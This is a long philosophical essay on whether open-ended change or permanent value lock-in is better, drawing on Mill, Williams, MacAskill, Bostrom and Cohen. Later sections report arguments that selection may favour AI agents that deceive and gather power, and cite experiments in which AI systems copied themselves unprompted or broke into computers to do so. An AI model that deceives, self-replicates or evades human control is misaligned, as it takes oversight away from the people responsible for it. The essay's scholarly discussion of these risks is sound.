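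In a later article also called *Duties to Endangered Species*, Rolston (1995) argues that a species that dies out naturally usually makes room for others, whereas extinctions that people cause close off future evolution. By this standard, the loss of a way of life could be acceptable if new ones grew up in its place. This test is workable for nature, leaving aside the suffering that evolution causes, but it is less helpful for morals, because a tyranny can also give rise to many new things.

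Vidal is the most explicit. He concedes that the lessons of evolution, such as when to explore and when to exploit what you already have, can help someone adapt for any purpose, including a bad one. He calls these lessons means, and looks for direction in what he calls developmental values, which include growth in knowledge and moral understanding for individuals, and more cooperation and less violence for societies.

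This rules out the inventive torturers but creates a difficulty for him. If peace and understanding are good only because they help evolution continue, then a violent process that lasted just as long would be just as good. If they are good for their own sake, then the continuation of evolution isn't the only ultimate good, and a fixed world with peace and understanding would have much of what matters.

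The same difficulty faces anyone who values only changes for the better, such as abolishing slavery but not bringing it back. The value then seems to lie in the improvement rather than in change itself, so a world that could not be improved would lose nothing by staying as it is.

One reply is that all change has some value, which bad results can outweigh. This implies that a society that keeps inventing cruelties is in one respect better than a society that sticks to one traditional cruelty, which is hard to believe. A more plausible reply is that novelty has value only when the new thing is good on other grounds. A new kind of friendship or music would then have extra value because it is new, but a new kind of torture would not. This position is consistent and gives change final value without implying that every change has value. But it makes the value of change depend on other values,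 so nobody can use it to settle which other things are good.

### Two histories with the same goods

Even with that condition, we might value creative processes only for what they produce. To test this, we need a case where the products are the same and only the process differs.

Suppose a burst of radiation will destroy two civilisations on distant planets tomorrow, painlessly and without warning. Over their histories they have had the same number of people, who were equally happy, and each has produced a thousand great works, discoveries and ways of life. The first was still producing them last week. The second produced its last one ten thousand years ago, and its people have lived contentedly with what they had ever since.

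If only products and happiness matter, the two histories are equally good. Someone who thinks the first is better seems to value the process as well.

A sceptic could explain this preference in other ways. Perhaps we are thinking of what the first civilisation would have gone on to produce without the radiation. But that is a reason to find its ending worse, not its history better. Or perhaps we imagine the first civilisation as more exciting, and so don't really believe that the people in both were equally happy. To address this, we can suppose that each generation in the second civilisation hides the old theorems and songs from its children, who find them again and are as thrilled as the original discoverers. The remaining difference is that none of these later discoveries is new to the world. Some people will still prefer the first history, and others will see no reason to.

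Those who think ongoing change is good in itself can point to similar judgements about single lives. Suppose two composers write the same symphonies and enjoy life equally, but one works until she dies at eighty, while the other finishes at forty and spends the next forty years listening to recordings. It is reasonable to think the first had the better life, because composing is a worthwhile thing to do.

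The sceptic can accept this and add composing to the list of goods. In that case the two civilisations never had the same goods, since one contained more real creation in its later years. This concedes much of what the holders of the view wanted, but the good is now something that people do rather than change as such, and it gives no special value to the evolution of crabs or of universes. Deutsch could probably accept that result, but Vidal could not.

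If people in the fixed world still write music and prove theorems, that world keeps much of the good of creating things. It lacks only the creation of new values and institutions, and someone who thinks this is most of what matters would need a separate argument for that claim.

We can also use the paired histories to see how large the loss would have to be to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a history's value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives in it. We can then ask how much smaller the creative civilisation could be and still be as good as the finished one. Someone who answers 10% thinks that ongoing creation raises a history's value by about a ninth. If Greaves's threshold is 80%, the fixed world is an existential catastrophe only if it is worth less than a fifth of the future we could otherwise expect. If that future is a creative civilisation of the same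 size, someone who calls the fixed world an existential catastrophe would have to prefer the creative civilisation even if it had only a fifth as many happy people. Some might accept this, but it is much more than a mild preference for the creative history.

A loss of that size could follow more easily from Whitehead's account, because friendship, art and everyday pleasure would also fade in a stale civilisation. But the fixed world would then be less happy than described, and the argument would depend on whether people go numb when nothing around them changes.

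## The view that lock-in is bad because present values may be wrong

Someone who sees no value in change for its own sake can still fear lock-in, because a society needs change to find and correct its moral errors.

### Mill on fallibility

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he defended free discussion against censorship. He wrote that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty, and that whole ages have been as mistaken as individuals. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered unusually just and tender-hearted. Yet Marcus persecuted the Christians because he believed that society would fall apart without the old religion.

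Mill considers the reply that governments have to act on beliefs that may be false. They levy taxes and fight wars, and nobody thinks they should stop because they have made mistakes. He agrees, but he sees a great difference between acting on a belief that critics are free to attack and stopping them from attacking it. Human judgement deserves trust only because "it can be set right when it is wrong", so a government that prevents correction removes the reason for trusting its own judgement.

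Lock-in goes further than censorship. A censor or his successors may relent, but in a locked-in world the successors will think exactly as he did.

Mill also thought that people learn which ways of life are good partly by trying them, because discussion alone is not enough. He called these trials "experiments of living". He counted the development of individuality as part of a good life, so he did not value variety only as a means. But his argument from fallibility requires only that a society with more experiments has more chances to notice its mistakes, and evidence could support or undermine that claim.

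### Moral errors that nobody has noticed

Mill's argument establishes that present values could be wrong, and the philosopher Evan Williams thinks they probably are. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society. He gives two reasons to think that modern Western societies are unknowingly committing one.

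One reason to think present values may be wrong is that nearly every society we know of has done terrible things with a clear conscience. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Like the Romans, we can see that our values have improved, without knowing how much they still need to.

The conclusion doesn't depend on our standards being right, even though we judged the Romans by them. Different societies have held incompatible values with equal confidence, so most of them must have been wrong about something, whichever of them was right.

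The other reason is that small chances of error add up. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as our use of prisons and our treatment of the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. We are therefore more likely than not to be catastrophically wrong about at least one practice, even though we are right to feel confident about each.

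The 46% figure assumes that the claims are independent. Williams points out that some errors exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of having made none would fall to 25%. But several errors may share a cause, such as a mistake about which beings matter morally. If the 15 claims were either all true or all false, the chance of no error would be 95%. The figure could therefore lie anywhere between 25% and 95%, but Williams expects a full list to be much longer than 15 and to include errors that nobody has thought of.

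The fixed world has no war or oppression, so its error would have to concern something this description leaves out. Its people might be mistreating animals, or using machines that are conscious without anyone realising it. The errors Williams has in mind would wrong around a million victims a year, or around a trillion over a million years.

He doubts that we can protect ourselves by avoiding each possible error separately. A country that fights fewer foreign wars avoids one kind of wrong, but it may abandon people to tyrants. He therefore recommends that societies learn faster and stay flexible enough to act on what they learn. For example, legislatures could add sunset clauses, which make a law lapse unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it.

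### What an earlier lock-in would have fixed

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses slavery to illustrate the danger of lock-in. In 1700, slavery was legal throughout the European empires' colonies, and very few Europeans were campaigning against it. If those empires had somehow fixed their values for good at that time, there would still be slaves a million years later, and educated people would presumably consider their society humane and well run.

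Williams describes a smaller-scale attempt at something like this, the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. The states never ratified it, and four years later they ratified an amendment that abolished slavery. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the Corwin Amendment, because they should have recognised that they might be wrong.

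A value system can also become dominant without any such law. Earthbound Report's review, *What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill* (2022), summarizes the book's account of Chinese philosophy, in which competing schools eventually gave way to one that prevailed for centuries. MacAskill thinks the world is now in a period of "plasticity", when several visions of a good society still compete, and that this period may end.

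The history of slavery doesn't show that change generally corrects errors. MacAskill himself argues that abolition could easily have failed, and that it owed much to a small number of campaigners. The same openness to change that made abolition possible later allowed Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union to bring back forced labour for millions of people.

### The value of waiting

Option value is what we gain by keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose there is a 60% chance that present values are right, and that a future with the right values is worth 100 and a future with the wrong ones is worth 20. Locking in present values then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

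Suppose people could instead wait and reflect. Waiting delays some of the benefits of a settled future, a loss of 5, but it raises the chance of ending up with the right values to 90%. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 5 = 87, which is 19 more than that of locking in now.

Waiting may also be dangerous. Let r be the chance that bad change destroys everything of value in the meantime. If people lose the 5 whether or not this happens, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 92 − 5. This falls below 68 once r exceeds 19/92, or about 21%. The table shows how the comparison changes with other assumptions.

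| Assumption | Lock in now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting raises the chance of right values from 60% to 90% | 68 | 87 |
| The same, with a 10% risk of losing everything | 68 | 77.8 |
| The same, with a 30% risk of losing everything | 68 | 59.4 |
| Waiting teaches people nothing, so the chance stays at 60% | 68 | 63 |
| Present values are 95% likely to be right, and waiting makes them certain to be | 96 | 95 |

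With these numbers, locking in early is a mistake but not an existential catastrophe. If humanity would otherwise wait, the expected value of the future is 87, and locking in now loses 19, or about 22%. For lock-in to count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test with a threshold of 50%, it would have to lose more than 43.5, which would require present values to have less than about a 29% chance of being right. With a threshold of 80%, lock-in could never count as one, because even the wrong values leave a future worth 20.

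So on this view, early lock-in is catastrophic only if present values are very likely to be wrong, or if wrong values would leave almost nothing worthwhile. Some people believe this. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If moral philosophers have no clue, 60% is far too high for a lock-in that happened soon.

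### The long reflection and the lock-in paradox

Ord proposes a long reflection, a debate about values to be held once humanity is safe. Until it ended, people would deliberately put off anything they couldn't undo, such as remaking human biology. *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Robin Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, collects suggestions for how long the debate should last, from centuries to a million years.

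Over such periods even tiny risks add up. In the example above, waiting stops being worthwhile once the total risk passes about 21%. If the reflection lasts 10,000 years, the annual risk has to stay below about one in 43,000. This helps explain why Ord wants safety to come first.

MacAskill wants the long reflection to include social experiments as well as philosophical debate. Different societies would try different arrangements, and people would move fairly freely between them, because their choices give some evidence about which societies are better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the EA Forum, quotes his suggestions for protecting this process. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and perhaps have international laws to stop any country from becoming too populous. Otherwise a culture could spread by conquest or a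 high birth rate, neither of which shows that its values are good.

Such rules work only if they last. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A guarantee of free speech, for instance, would be of little use if any majority that disliked criticism could repeal it.

His answer is to settle the process and leave the result open. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares this to the convention that wrote the United States constitution, which set up a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. The convention is a less reassuring precedent than he suggests, because the delegates designed a process for correcting mistakes but protected some of their own mistakes from it. Article V, which sets out how to amend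 the constitution, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Under the same article, a state still cannot lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent.

Whoever designs a process also has to make value judgments, such as whether children, animals or AI systems get a voice and who counts as arguing in good faith. If the designers get these wrong, the process may never reveal the error, because the people who would complain are excluded from it.

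MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces the term for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if its members don't know what that future is. He wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but also to have structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so the paradox remains.

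He would accept some lock-in if the alternative were worse. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as saying that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". A society that permanently valued exploration might meet Finnveden and colleagues' definition of value lock-in but could still revise most of its other beliefs. Exploration seems to be the least dangerous value to lock in, though even that could be a mistake if some experiments are terrible.

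### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks that any body strong enough to protect the long reflection could itself lead to lock-in. He points out on Overcoming Bias that small choices by many people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, some American towns are now usable only by car. No single irreversible decision caused this, but undoing it would mean rebuilding the towns. A world government would have to intrude on ordinary life far more to prevent all such changes for centuries than to prevent a nuclear war.

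He also expects that generations who had known only debate would come to see a static world as normal and even ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, turning the reflection into the fixed world.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes a similar complaint about limits on competition between countries. He says competition might also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses they would converge much faster under a central body that could regulate it. He doubts that a single power is likely to take over and keep its values stable forever, but he thinks MacAskill's remedies make this more likely.

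Ord anticipated part of this. He warns that a politically uniform world state could lock in bad values, and he prefers to rely on a minimum of binding international rules. Such rules may be enough to control nuclear weapons or engineered plagues, but they would do little about gradual changes in how people live.

Defenders of the long reflection could say that it needs to stop only changes that are irreversible in principle. But this rule would stop very little, because people could in principle reverse almost anything short of extinction with enough effort. A short list of forbidden actions might work better. For example, a ban on sending self-sufficient colonies to other stars would require inspecting launches, which is far less intrusive than supervising everyday life.

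MacAskill himself responds that power should be spread widely. He tells Wiblin that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and that people with total power are less likely to improve their views because nobody argues with them as an equal. He admits a "huge tension" between this view and his research on how a group of countries might build superintelligent AI together. He defends the research by arguing that a project run by one country would be worse, because one democracy might well become authoritarian but five are unlikely to do so at once.

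If each of the five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 1 in 3,000. The real chances would not be independent, because the same technology or crisis could undermine all five governments. So a coalition is safer than one country, but by much less than that calculation suggests.

Sunset clauses are one way to deal with the veto. The central body's authority could lapse every fifty years unless a large majority voted to renew it. A small group could then end the reflection but not prolong it. That group might end it too soon, but someone who fears a permanent world government more than a hasty decision should accept that risk.

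### Whether more time would improve values

The case for waiting also assumes that people who reflect for longer end up with better values. Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he compares moral argument with statistics. When a new statistical test comes into use, we can trace it to its inventor and the teachers who spread it, and its details affect the results. But the moral arguments people cite look much like ones already known in ancient times. He thinks people may behave better now because they are richer and safer. Or values may have drifted, and we call the result progress because we judge the past by our own standards.

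Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, find inadequate evidence that large numbers of people reason their way to better moral beliefs. One prominent theory relies on three studies in which people judged imaginary cases of killing one person to save five. The order of the cases affected their answers, and the theory's proponents took this as a sign that people were trying to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden object that the effect has several other possible explanations, and that such cases may reveal little about how people come to reject slavery or sexism. They conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

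Their criticism concerns reasoning as a direct cause. Reasoning may also work indirectly, by convincing a few people whose conclusions then spread through law, prestige or conformity. Abolition could have happened this way if a small group of campaigners mattered as much as MacAskill thinks.

Forethought raises the possibility that moral progress happens partly because the old die and the young form their views afresh, rather than because people are persuaded by argument. If so, people who could choose their children's values might end moral progress even without a dictator. The fixed world, where every child learns the same morals, would also have lost this means of correction.

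The long reflection might even make people worse at moral thinking. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, people who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering, and a society without these pressures could fall for ideas that are merely catchy. The post's historical example is Japan, which shut out most foreigners for over two centuries without, as far as its author knows, making any great advance. This is thin evidence, and Japanese mathematicians did original work in that period. A reader's comment on the post adds that many people form their deepest moral commitments in response to urgent suffering, so people who grew up in a world without emergencies might form different ones.

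Even the proposal's supporters don't assume that everyone would come to agree on the truth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that neither the extent of current agreement nor moral progress to date justifies optimism about this.

The 90% is therefore the least well-supported number in the worked example. But waiting can be worthwhile even if it helps much less than that. Waiting loses 5, so it needs to raise the chance of right values from 60% to just over 66%. Suppose that reflection either raises the chance to 90% or does nothing. Leaving aside the risk of bad change, someone who gives reflection about a one-in-five chance of working should be roughly indifferent between waiting and locking in now. The doubts about moral reasoning are serious, but they hardly justify putting that chance much lower.

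### Whether anyone could know that their values were right

If change matters only because it can correct errors, a fixed world with the right values is not a catastrophe. In the worked example, such a world is worth 100, which is more than waiting could produce.

"Right" has to cover more than moral principles here. Williams notes that people can do terrible things because of a factual mistake, such as not realising that an animal is self-aware. The fixed world can't change its institutions, so they would have to suit every fact its scientists might ever discover, which is much harder than having the right principles.

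Mill also thought that people who never hear their beliefs challenged lose their grasp of what those beliefs mean, even when the beliefs are true. Yet he expected more and more truths to become settled as humanity improved, and he considered this inevitable and indispensable. He wanted teachers to find some substitute for live opponents. The fixed world could provide such a substitute, for instance by training some of its citizens to argue against its laws.

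People in a locked-in society could not rely on their feeling of certainty. Forethought suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own minds, and that a zealot might choose to make a belief unshakeable. If a whole society did this, everyone would agree and nobody would have doubts, but neither fact would be evidence that they were right.

A long period of open criticism would be better evidence. Suppose that after much reflection a society has a 90% chance of having the right values. If its values are wrong, there is a 50% chance in each century that someone exposes the error. If a thousand years pass and nobody exposes an error, the chance that its values are wrong falls from 10% to about one in 9,000.

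But some errors may be impossible for that society to notice, however long it argues. If such errors account for half of the original 10% chance of error, a thousand years without finding one would reduce the chance only to about 5%, and another million years would barely change it. Its people would never know that their values were right, but they would have little reason to keep reflecting, because they could expect to learn almost nothing more.

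That would justify ending the long reflection, but not giving up the ability to change. People who are content with their laws lose little by keeping the power to amend them, unless someone might use that power badly. The case for making values permanent must therefore rest on the harm later changes could do.

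## The view that some things should be made permanent

Later changes could do enormous harm even if nobody intends it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which competition keeps producing more complex and intelligent things until nobody is left to enjoy them. Bostrom sees no strong reason to rule out such a future, though he doesn't predict it.

Bostrom thinks the obvious objection to making some things permanent, that change has gone well so far, is weaker than it looks. Evolution started with single cells and produced people, and the last few centuries brought longer lives and better government. He calls the belief that this will continue the Panglossian view. But if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to look back on their planet's history would still see progress, because no one would have evolved on the other planets.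 Even if progress was bound to happen until now, the conditions that produced it may not last.

### How competition could remove what people value

One of Bostrom's scenarios, the "Mindless Outsourcers", goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers learn to copy a human brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks. Some of these copies, called uploads, make many further copies of themselves.
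2. Researchers learn to separate the parts of a mind and to connect parts that come from different minds. An upload can now hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and later a language module, and then one that makes its personal decisions.
3. Modules that fit a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and spread.
4. Uploads that still do everything for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time they lose out.
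5. The economy comes to consist of modules working for one another, in combinations that no longer resemble a human mind and may not be conscious.

Bostrom worries that a rich and ingenious society might contain nobody whose welfare matters, though he has no objection to minds made of silicon. Such a society would have companies with no people in them, and we don't think a company has feelings apart from those of its people.

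In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work. People joke, dance and fall in love because such habits helped their ancestors reproduce, in some cases by advertising health or wealth to mates. Uploads might not need mates, and an auditor could inspect an upload directly and certify its abilities, which would take less effort than judging it by displays such as poetry.

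We can be inefficient now because our economies have grown faster than our populations. Uploads could reverse this. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days, and their average income would fall to the cost of running one. An upload that spent anything on music would then have less to spend on copies.

The process could also be slow. If agents who only work made up 1% of a population and their numbers grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, they would make up about 99.5% after a thousand years. Bostrom thinks this would be a disaster even if the number of others never fell, because the workers would have taken nearly all the space and energy that others could have put to better use.

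These futures are a problem for Vidal's view that continuing evolution is the ultimate good. The outsourcers' world might evolve forever, but it would be worth almost nothing if value requires somebody to experience it. By Greaves's test, it could easily be an existential catastrophe even though change would never stop.

### Why Bostrom thought only global coordination would work

One remedy would be to stop harmful kinds of agent from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes when uploads copy themselves, but new kinds of agent also come from learning, growing up and combining modules in new ways. Stopping all of these might take a static society that bans experiments and social reorganisation. Bostrom, who made one of the best-known arguments for controlling change, rejects this outcome, saying that such a "fossilized world seems intrinsically undesirable".

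He prefers to alter what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds we value, so that those minds always have a niche where they do best. He gives three reasons for not leaving this to the market. The more productive agents might rob the others or buy favourable laws. Some of the others might gradually come to share the workers' preferences. And even if everyone wanted conscious, playful beings to exist in a million years, each person would be tempted to let someone else pay for it.

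A single country that adopted this policy would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. He thinks a singleton could allow plenty of experimentation, because it could still step in if something went wrong. He admits that creating one might raise the risk of permanent global oppression.

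Sunset clauses might reassure critics of a world government, but they would be risky here. If the central power lapsed for a few months, uploads that doubled every day could leave the world unable to recover. Bostrom's argument therefore supports making at least the power to intervene nearly permanent.

The strength of the argument depends on whether valuing anything besides growth makes an agent less competitive. Finnveden and colleagues describe conditions under which it might not. If advanced AI systems can pursue any final goal equally well, someone who loves poetry could have her machines build and defend as fast as anyone else's, and put off the poetry until the competition is over. She would have to rely on the machines, and the competition might last a very long time. Still, Bostrom's "only" looks too strong. He describes another way out, in which some agents who still enjoy life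 join the winning side of a war and secure a permanent guarantee of safety, though he thinks this route would involve losses and risks.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence without assuming that anyone would upload a brain. He argues that companies and armies will keep and copy whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent never to get caught breaking it, the second agent has more options and will tend to do better. After many rounds of copying, the most common agents would be those that deceive people and gather power, even if some developers had built kinder ones.

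Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this selection may be more like domestication than natural selection in the wild. Breeders can choose to breed gentle dogs. Buyers of AI systems might likewise prefer docile products, so fierce competition between firms need not produce selfish machines.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen drew a similar line between safe and dangerous systems. He argues that living things have values because they must keep themselves going, and that natural selection removed those that did it badly. In his view, present language models have no such drive. They take their goals from users, and people keep the versions they find useful. The danger would come from agents that spread because they are good at growing and copying themselves, whether or not they are useful. If such agents needed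 electricity to make copies, for example, they might start competing with people for it.

This distinction resembles one drawn earlier that year in *Evolvable AI* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they are less reassured by breeder scenarios. In *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), they point out that developers mostly judge a complex system by how it behaves in tests, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers to copy themselves. They don't attribute this behaviour to evolution, but it means that AI systems may not need any new ability to move from a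 breeder scenario to an ecosystem one.

According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be central and complete. The case for this restriction is fairly strong whichever side is right about the timing, because Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous and disputes only how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot apply such a rule until they can measure when a system has become able to evolve.

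### Whether good institutions last without protection

Good values face threats other than competition. Finnveden and colleagues point out that anyone who wants humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run may need some kinds of stability. Small annual risks add up over time, as they do in a long reflection. If a democracy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

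The result changes if the regime that replaces a democracy can itself fall. If a tyranny has a one in a hundred chance each year of giving way to democracy again, people would live under democracy about 91% of the time in the long run, even without permanent protection. So a free society has the most reason to entrench itself if its enemies could otherwise entrench themselves first, and much less reason to try if nobody can make a regime permanent.

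### Keeping what already exists

In the arguments so far, change threatens things that are better than whatever would replace them. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the egalitarian philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, which sometimes gives us reason to keep them even when the replacement would be better. He gives three grounds for this bias. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for how much value it has. We can value it because of its special relation to us. And we should accept some things as given instead of treating the whole world as material to improve.

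Bader (2013) states the bias as a formula in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay. If an existing thing has value x and a possible replacement has value y, we should replace it only if y − x > Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the extra weight given to the existing thing. Suppose a village has a festival worth 100, and the extra weight is always 20. The villagers should turn down a new festival worth 115 but accept one worth 130.

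Bader objects that if the villagers wrongly adopt the festival worth 115, it becomes the existing one, and under this rule they should then refuse the festival worth 130, because the gain is only 15. The rule can also block gradual improvement. Three improvements of 15 each would add 45, but the villagers would turn down the first and never reach the others. They would accept a single improvement of 45, though most conservatives would prefer gradual change to sudden change.

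He also wonders whether we should have a matching bias against existing bad things. If so, we could replace each bad thing with a slightly worse one and count every exchange as an improvement, until we were miserable. He suggests treating existing things as having a status we ought to respect, rather than extra value.

Some philosophers explain the attraction of Cohen's view without his theory of value. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that an old thing's history can be part of its value, so the "better" replacement may not be better. Quigley (2024) starts in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* from the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives and suffer when they lose them. Someone who is always looking for improvements may also be less happy than someone who is content.

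Quigley's explanation seems to account for most of what people feel about a threatened town or language, but it supports slow change more than permanence. People born after a change have no attachment to what came before and will grow attached to whatever they find.

Quigley also discusses a test by the philosopher O'Brien that excludes the influence of attachment. It compares two histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed and then ends. In the second, it begins at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. The fixed world does well by this standard, because its institutions never end. But Quigley doubts that all sensible people would agree, and it is hard to believe that this preference could outweigh large differences in how people live.

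Cohen's bias does not justify the fixed world anyway, because it is limited and a large enough improvement should outweigh it. His third ground even counts against trying to settle the future permanently. He found an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant, and a generation that settled the values of all later generations would be taking that attitude towards its descendants. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, develops the same ground into an appreciative stance towards the given world, which would also include future people who want things we don't want.

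### The suffering that evolution caused

Evolution on Earth is the best example we have of open-ended change, and it has hurt an enormous number of animals. A female cod lays millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to breed. Fish larvae may feel nothing, but many young mice and songbirds also starve or are eaten. Natural selection favors pain that helps animals reproduce, but it has no tendency to remove pain that comes too late to help, such as the pain of a gazelle that a lion has already caught.

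If the process were good regardless of its results, it would be good even if it had produced only suffering, which is very hard to accept. Bostrom makes a similar point about fitness. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should conclude from this that the outcome was good.

People who value change have several replies. Rolston, for example, could weigh the suffering against the good of new species, but the suffering may outweigh that good.

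A better reply is that the suffering came from biological evolution, which is only one mechanism of change and one in which most organisms die young. Art, science and customs can change without those deaths, as when a composer abandons a bad melody. Someone could therefore value open-ended change in those areas while regretting how evolution works.

They could also point out that evolution eventually produced beings who care about suffering and can invent anaesthetics. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), a paper on AI systems modelled on evolution, goes further and suggests that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans having risen above the rule that produced them, which was to survive and reproduce. Love and justice would disappear as inefficient if we organised society purely to maximise reproduction. If this is right, the most valuable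 product of open-ended evolution was the ability to stop obeying its rule, which supports steering change as much as it supports leaving it unguided.

Animal suffering doesn't straightforwardly support permanence either. If the world became fixed before its people learned to care about wild animals, the animals' suffering would continue for as long as that world did.

### Systems that never stop inventing

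Researchers trying to build open-ended AI face the problem of control directly. An ordinary AI system learns to do well by some fixed measure, but an open-ended one has no final goal. POET, for instance, generates new environments for AI agents and trains the agents to cope with them, so the environments and the agents keep creating new problems for each other.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, what the process rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Human evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to pursue food and sex. Hunger once served reproduction well, but it now leads many people to overeat. In an open-ended system, these three things are hard to align, because the designers reward whatever they guess will eventually lead to something good.

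Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. The definition they adopt requires novelty and learnability. Novelty means that if an observer studies everything a system has made so far and then stops learning, then however far ahead we look, the system will later make something this observer would predict even less well. Learnability means that an observer who kept studying would predict the system's later products better.

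So a safety test can go out of date. A system that makes scientific discoveries might pass every test today and design a dangerous virus next year. Its parts can also be safe separately but harmful together, as when several agents that would rather do no harm end up in a contest where each must harm the others. Sheth and colleagues conclude that developers cannot have safety, speed and novelty all at once, so they must limit one.

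We should be careful about applying this to societies. The definition implies that new products will surprise us, but a surprise can be harmless. A system that only writes melodies could surprise its listeners forever without ever designing a virus. The learnability condition is also somewhat reassuring, because people who keep watching the process can keep getting better at predicting it. Both points favour limiting what a process can do and continuing to supervise it, rather than stopping it.

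### Fixing outcomes and fixing protections

A society can make an outcome permanent, such as a state religion or a complete legal code. It can also make a protection permanent, such as a ban on slavery, which rules out one way of treating people and leaves nearly everything else open. The fixed world makes outcomes permanent, but most of the arguments for stability support only permanent protections.

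Once we draw this distinction, much of the disagreement disappears. People who value change for its own sake lose little from a ban on slavery, since few of them would welcome a new form of it. People who fear moral error already accept some entrenched rules because of the lock-in paradox. Bostrom wants a singleton that leaves room for experiment.

We can decide whether to make a rule permanent by comparing the expected harms of two mistakes. Let p be the chance that later people would wrongly abolish the rule, and H the harm if they did. Let q be the chance that the rule is itself a mistake, and M the harm of never being able to change it. A permanent rule is better, roughly, if pH > qM. For a ban on slavery, suppose p is 10%, q is 0.1%, and H and M are both 50. Then pH is 5 and qM is 0.05, so the ban should be permanent. For a ban on altering human biology, q might be 40%. If the other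 numbers stay the same, pH is still 5 but qM is 20, so later generations should be free to repeal the ban.

People who hold these positions still disagree about several things, including how to word a protection that has to last. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States made an exception for the punishment of crime, and if nobody could ever have changed its text, the exception would be permanent too. A ban written only for humans might fail to protect conscious machines, while the effect of a vague ban would depend on whoever interpreted it. It might be best to make a rule easy to extend and nearly impossible to weaken, but people will dispute which changes are extensions. Opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights, for example, both say they want to extend basic rights.

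Bostrom's taxes and subsidies show how a rule meant as a protection can end up fixing an outcome. They are meant to protect conscious beings who enjoy life, but officials would have to decide which beings those are. If their theory of consciousness were wrong, they could spend a billion years subsidising machines that aren't conscious and taxing beings that are. A rule against copying AI systems without permission needs no such theory, so it is a better candidate for permanence.

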